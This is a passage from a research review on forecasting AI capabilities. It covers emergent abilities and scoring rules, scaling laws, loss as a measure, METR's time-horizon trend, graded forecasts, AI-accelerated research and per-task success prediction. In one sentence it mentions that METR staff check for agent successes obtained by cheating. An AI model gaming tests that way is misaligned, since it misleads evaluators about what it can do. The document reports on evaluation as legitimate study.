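"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic became a smooth rise when answers were scored by the number of changes needed to correct them. More test questions also showed that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice grade. A strict enough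 scoring rule even produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks.

That is a strong explanation for arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. It works less well for some other tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same pre-training loss. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

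*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a further complication with multiple-choice questions. The model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 20% and one wrong option 15%, while a bigger model gives them 30% and 35%. The bigger model picks the wrong option, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than the small model did. Forecasting a model's score therefore requires forecasting the probability of every option.

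Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead looked for early signs of an ability in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they trained small models further on examples of the task, which made performance start to rise at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They then measured how that starting point moved as they used fewer examples, and extrapolated to none. In some cases this correctly predicted an ability in models with up to four times as much compute. That margin is useful, but far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's coding forecast.

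### Why smooth progress does not give a date

Even if Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's explanation holds for every jump, and some underlying measure always improves smoothly, forecasters still have to use that measure to predict the all-or-nothing score, which is the one that matters for many jobs. A person who asks an agent to transfer money has no use for 19 correct tokens out of 20 if the wrong one is a digit in the account number.

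Small errors in predicting a model's reliability on each step can become large errors in predicting its success on a long job. If an agent must get 200 steps right in a row, it completes 13% of its jobs when each step succeeds 99% of the time, 37% at 99.5%, and 82% at 99.9%. A forecast that is off by half a percentage point per step can therefore be off by a factor of almost three for the job. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but forecasters must then also predict how often the next model will do so.

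The forecaster would also need to know how well the model will do on the steps that matter. An average over ordinary text includes many easy tokens, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, but success at a task may depend on a few hard ones. Researchers also often find the right smooth measure only after the ability has appeared, when they know what to look for.

A recent disclosure by OpenAI shows that knowing a model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A model at that level gives the next token of OpenAI's code a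 probability of about one half, on a geometric average. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has full access to the loss curve, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores, and Meta forecast scores on a science benchmark. Both forecasts concerned skills that the developers had already thought to measure and that smaller or older models already partly had. They are exceptions to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. For other skills, the claim seems fair.

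Before training starts, a developer can foresee that a much lower loss will probably bring new abilities, even if it cannot predict which ones. It therefore has reason to plan a broad search for them once the model exists, and the fact that nobody predicted a particular skill is a weak excuse for not having looked.

### Forecasts from existing models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and only the developer can train them using its own methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that other people had already trained. Scores on standard benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few numbers could summarise each model's scores. One number alone captured about 80% of the variation between models.

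Within a family of models, these capability numbers rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Each family has its own line because some developers get more capability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve then links capability to the score on a harder task. The method fits this curve to data from many families, so it has far more points along the curve than one developer's small runs would give.

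"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to weaker models and checked them against stronger ones that had been held back. Several abilities that had looked emergent followed the predicted curves, and GPT-4's performance as an agent was close to what the paper predicted from simpler benchmarks. The agent test is less convincing because few models had agent scores at the time. A model that doesn't exist yet has no benchmark scores, so the forecaster must first estimate them from the trend in its model family, which adds another source of error.

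Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to replace them with cheap questions in *PACE*. One SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a question from most of the cheap benchmarks they considered costs less than two cents. From 19 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning and following instructions, they picked the questions whose results best tracked agent scores across models, and found that about 100 were enough. A regression then predicted the agent score from a weighted sum of the results.

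They tested the method by fitting it to 13 of their 14 models and predicting the scores of the remaining one, repeating this for each model in turn. The average error was under 4 points on a 100-point scale across four agent benchmarks. When they used the method to predict which of two models was the better agent, the prediction was right about 85% of the time.

That is good enough for choosing between models on sale today, but it is much weaker evidence about future ones. Unless the model being predicted was the strongest on a benchmark, at least one of the 13 others was stronger, so the method was mostly filling in gaps between known results. The method also needs the model's answers to 100 questions, which a model that has not been trained yet cannot provide.

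A developer can make a somewhat earlier forecast by testing a model partway through its pre-training. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *MobileLLM-R2*, using small models meant to run on phones. A model can hardly use tools at that stage because it learns most of that skill in post-training. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50,000 training steps, gave each copy the same post-training, and measured how well it then used tools. They fitted a regression to predict this result from what each copy could do before post-training.

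The inputs were scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and *sampling lift*, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries minus the share solved in a single try. A large lift means the model can find many solutions but not yet reliably, and post-training can improve its reliability. Programming benchmarks had the largest weight in the prediction, at 37.7%.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the regression to copies from before step 500,000 and tested it on later ones. The predictions tracked the measured scores in a chart, but the main text doesn't give an average error. All the copies came from one run of 600,000 steps, with only about nine to fit 21 inputs to and about three to test on. The method looks useful for deciding when to stop pre-training, which is what they used it for. There is little reason to expect the regression's weights to work for a different model or a much larger one.

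Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 a written description of a test, with the test's name and results removed, and asked it to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. On results from papers published in 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended, its average error was 14.8 points out of 100. Always guessing the overall average score gave an error of 23.0 points. On a smaller set, seven doctoral students in the field were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average score.

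So a description contains some information about difficulty, and GPT-5 extracted more of it than the students did. But with a typical error of about 15 points, the actual score could easily be 45% or 75% when the forecast is 60%. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder, especially when the real difference was large. In these experiments the test was new, but the model was old and much had been written about it. A forecast for a new model would lack that information.

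### Why compute has become a weaker guide

If everyone trained in the same way, compute alone would say a lot about a model. In practice, developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. One can put this into the scaling law by multiplying the compute by an efficiency factor g:

L = L∞ + a(gC)^(−b)

Using a law fitted to last year's recipe means assuming g = 1. If the new recipe has g = 10, the law underestimates the new model as much as if its compute had been understated by a factor of ten.

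Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public methods had improved. They trained models with the recipes and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model designs and training methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and Davidson's example suggests that gains at that size may differ considerably from those in a full-scale run.

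Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that improved algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research. Anthropic has since reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

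A forecaster might start from the loss instead of compute. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but pre-training loss doesn't include whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The figures below come from a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher index means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
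|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Ranking the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. Similarly, oaoage gives three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet indexes of 130, 133 and 140, though their losses are nearly identical.

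Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that a model's abilities can depend heavily on post-training. After pre-training, they trained a small model on different kinds of examples and tested it on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The version trained only on long reasoning problems fixed none of them, the version trained only on examples of agents at work fixed 25.4%, and the version trained on both fixed 27.0%. All three came from the same pre-training run, so nobody could have predicted these differences from its compute and loss. Zhao and colleagues also found that post-training could not reliably supply abilities for which pre-training had laid no foundation, so a forecast that ignored pre-training would also go wrong.

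Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses more tokens per word tends to have a lower loss per token. A capable model can also have a high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to some of the correct tokens.

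OpenAI's own loss curve also became steeper. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI published the models' dates but not their compute, which Raschka would have liked to see on the chart. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so they can't fit a scaling law to the curve.

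Developers usually keep training compute secret, which makes it harder for everyone else to predict a model's abilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and Kaplan's co-author in 2020, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, along with attention to what the models can do. A sponsor can ask for the compute, the losses and the results of the small runs before it pays for the training run. A deployer that buys access to the finished model usually gets none of this information, so it has to rely on the developer's tests and its own.

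## Extrapolating trends in what agents can do

People outside an AI company rarely know its models' training compute or loss, but they can test the agents it has released. If agents have improved steadily from year to year, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing how developers will build the next ones. Most benchmarks are a poor basis for this because models reach the top of the scale within a year or two. The most widely used alternative is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

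### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer fixes a bug in 30 minutes and another in 120, the task counts as √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes long.

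An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the runs. METR's staff check for successes that the agent got by cheating. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length for a person, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for capability, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A higher α means a more able agent, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

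In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that a forum user quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.56. On that curve GPT-5 completes 89% of ten-minute tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. Still, a two-hour horizon is little reassurance to a deployer who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100.

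An agent with a two-hour time horizon, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, may consistently succeed on some of those tasks and consistently fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer with a particular job in mind can learn more by having the agent try that job several times than by looking at its time horizon.

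The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

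### From a measurement to a forecast

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a forecaster can extend it with

H(m) = H₀ · 2^(m/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon, m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Three doubling times give very different forecasts from that starting point.

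| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 5 months | 11 hours | 26 hours | 139 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16 hours | 50 hours | 508 hours |

The fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two, and past data don't settle which rate to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Fitting the whole record instead of the last two years means betting that the recent speed-up won't last.

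METR compared other curves in its original paper, and an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also considered a curve that levels off, but nobody can estimate where growth will level off from data in which it hasn't begun to slow. Similarly, a developer can't tell where a task score will start to rise while every small model is still guessing.

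### How firm the scale is

An agent's measured time horizon depends on the tasks used as well as on the agent. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and repaired or removed some faulty ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. Because older models' horizons got shorter and newer models' got longer, the measured doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

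The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the 228 tasks lack valid human timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for tasks that take eight hours or more, because METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31.

These errors affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with different treatments of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the trend line moves up but keeps the same slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and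 METR might have made such an error if it gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different doubt, about whether equal distances on the chart represent equal gains. They allowed the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI to be nonlinear, and found that it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But anyone who extends the line assumes that the next stretch of the scale won't be unusually easy or hard, and METR has too few long tasks to provide much evidence about that.

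### Forecasts and outcomes

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Her median implies that the horizon would double every 5.3 months from a starting point of five hours, a little faster than the long-run trend.

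Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. To get there from 12 hours, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months.

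On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At face value, this makes Cotra's January median only three hours too low and her March guess almost four times too high. However, the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer than the original tasks and, in some cases, more open-ended. If the same model could manage 60 hours on tasks of the old kind, the March guess would be proportionally closer. METR would have to run the same models on both sets to find out, but it has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on the old set are unreliable, so neither forecast can be properly graded on the old tasks.

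Forecasts of scores on a fixed benchmark are easier to grade. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, but Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best score had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. They also underestimated progress on the broad exam MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. They overestimated how quickly models would improve at recognizing deliberately misleading images.

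Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used extrapolation instead of judgment. They predicted how highly people would rate future chatbots from the chatbots' release dates, then predicted agents' benchmark scores from those ratings. For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, they forecast 54% with light elicitation and 87% with the best elicitation available. Anthropic had by then reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. With a simple agent that could only type commands, the same model scored about 74%, roughly 20 points above the lower forecast. Careful elicitation was forecast to still add about 33 points but added only about seven, apparently because newer models need less help.

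Several people expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. One commenter in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another commenter added that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

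The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August the group barely changed its forecasts. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

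The revision followed a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, their model failed badly. But the figure has wide error bars, so the miss is less clear-cut than the one Steinhardt's forecasters made on MATH.

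Errors have therefore gone both ways, but the underestimates look more persistent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. If the errors had been only random, the forecasts would have moved later about as often as earlier. Sarma and colleagues also warn that very few forecasts in the field have reached their target dates, which makes it hard to judge anyone's accuracy.

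Widening the forecast range, with more room at the top, is easier to defend than doubling every forecast, which would have made the optimistic ones about 2025 even less accurate. In January 2026, a deployer planning for agents in December could have foreseen horizons anywhere from about 15 to 50 hours, so it would have a poor excuse for safeguards that assumed agents would still struggle with a day's work.

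### How much evidence there is

Most of the graded forecasts about agents depend on measurements by one organisation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's records up to 12 August 2026, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 results come from the same tasks and method, so they can all share the same error and are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements.

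Costa wanted to relate agents' abilities to training compute, which requires both numbers for the same system. He had a compute estimate for 43 of his 62 systems and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 that he selected. A line through the seven systems with both numbers would therefore describe only closed models released before 2026.

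Costa also checked whether METR's old and new scales could be joined. On the seven systems he could compare, a doubling on the old scale matched an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. The 95% interval runs from just over 2.0 to 2.6, so the difference may be small, but it compounds. At the 2.3 estimate, a tenfold gain on the old scale would be a sixteenfold gain on the new one. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 shared systems. The 62 systems are a selected sample, and someone who chose others would get different percentages. The shortage of overlapping measurements is less likely to result from the selection, because developers of closed models seldom publish their compute.

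Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce the dependence on any single test by joining many benchmarks together. They fitted

score = σ(a(C − D))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is the capability of a model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and a is the benchmark's slope. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values of C if other models link their tests. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

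To test whether C predicted anything beyond the benchmarks used to compute it, they compared it with METR's horizons. They fitted a line from C to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Individually, the 18 benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. The line puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured at the time.

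That is a good result, but the test was only partly a forecast. Ho and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so the line could be fitted to models released after the ones it predicted. The test shows that benchmark scores and time horizons rise together and that one could be used to estimate the other for an existing model, but not that either will keep rising at the same rate. Ho and colleagues also extended their trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

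### How the trend could break

A trend in time horizons might break because several people can usefully divide a month-long project, unlike a short task such as fixing one failing test. Cotra suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with some agents assigning work to others. The measured horizon would then rise sharply or stop being very informative. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that need no shared understanding might itself be a two-month task.

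METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule is harder to apply to a large piece of software, because nobody knows how well the work can be split into separate tasks until someone tries.

Automated research could also break the trend, by changing the speed at which people and machines make new models. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of progress by s. A doubling time of d months becomes d/s, so seven months become 4.1 when s is 1.7. As long as s stays constant, the line on the chart is steeper but still straight. But better models may do more of the research and raise s again, in which case each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

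7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Real progress would run into limits on chips, electricity and experiments long before infinitely many doublings. The sum still explains why forecasters who agree about the past can disagree by years about the future. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project called this sensitivity a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons. It added that no one knows how long a horizon would be needed to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

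Bottlenecks work against acceleration. If AI makes a fraction f of research work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

s = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

When AI does half the work ten times faster, the overall speedup s is only 1.8. Even instant coding couldn't raise s above 2 if the other half were waiting for experiments and deciding which to run. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a research note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies its individual researchers are only somewhat more than twice as productive.

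The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the capability index of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speedup from AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, in line with the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7.

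Both numbers could be wrong. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR described the 80% as a guess. It concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. The AI Futures Project's revision relies on this study more than on any other source, so it is less independent of METR's measurements than its several forecasting methods might suggest.

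Progress may also have sped up because of a one-off gain from a new training method, which would make the line steeper for a while without making it curve upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. The steeper loss curve that OpenAI disclosed doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

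Research also requires judgment, and agents are weaker there. METR's November report included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for its researchers to grade. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to study, that will limit progress however good agents become at coding.

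Data from inside the companies point to slower progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal tasks with extrapolations of METR's trend for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap could come from differences between the tasks, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It is harder to explain this way why OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026. METR's guess implies that AI was already making Anthropic's progress considerably faster in those months.

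## Predicting how a system will reason and act on a new task

Benchmark scores and time horizons summarise a system's results over many tasks. But a deployer often wants to know whether an agent will do one particular job properly and what else it might do along the way. Researchers call a forecast about a single job *instance-level prediction*.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all succeed 62.5% of the time. System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Predicting whether C or D will succeed requires knowing both. E and F have no simple pattern of failure that either factor reveals. A passenger can check the map to decide when not to use A, but the map and the weather are little help in predicting F, so A is much safer to own despite having the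 same average success rate.

### A forecast for each job

The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster in a given class can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast probability of success, v is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), S is a penalty for being wrong, and the minimum runs over all the forecasters in the class. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p̂ − v)². If every trip either succeeds or fails, a passenger who forecasts 62.5% every time has an average penalty of

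0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² = 0.234

With system A, a passenger who checks the map can get an average penalty close to 0. With system F, a simple formula based on road and weather will do little better than 0.234. Some of the error may be impossible to remove. If a coin randomly lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has an average penalty of 0.21.

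The definition includes the class of forecasters because predictability depends on who is predicting and what they have to work with. A developer with thousands of test results may be able to forecast failures that look random to a user.

Predicting a system's performance is useful when someone can use the forecast to reject tasks the system is likely to fail. Predictability alone is not enough, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which four versions of GPT-3 converted messy data into a standard format. A small separate model, called an *assessor*, was trained on past results to predict whether GPT-3 would get each item right. Rejecting every item with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

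GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide than the assessor, with a Brier score of 0.096 for the largest version against 0.125 for the assessor. But getting a model's confidence requires running it, and further training on human preferences can make that confidence less accurate. People can also make forecasts. Language models tend to fail on the questions that people consider difficult, but people make poor use of this when they check a model's answers.

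### Matching a task's demands to a system's abilities

An assessor trained on one kind of task may be useless for another. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by describing all tasks in the same terms. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

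Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the set correctly. In OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Their creators describe both sets as tests of mathematical reasoning, so a deployer who had seen only the first score would have badly overestimated the second.

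They trained an assessor for each model to predict from the demand levels alone whether the model would succeed on a given question. They measured the assessor's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A perfect assessor scores 1, while a benchmark average scores 0.5, the same as chance, because it gives every question the same forecast. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

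| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A calibration error of 0.04 means that the forecast probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to estimate how many of a thousand new questions a model will get right. The forecasts are less reliable for a single question, because an AUROC of 0.75 means that when the assessor compares a question the model gets right with one it gets wrong, it rates the latter as more likely to be answered correctly a quarter of the time.

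*ADeLe*, an announcement by Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.852 on unfamiliar tasks. AUROC is also not the percentage of forecasts that are right.

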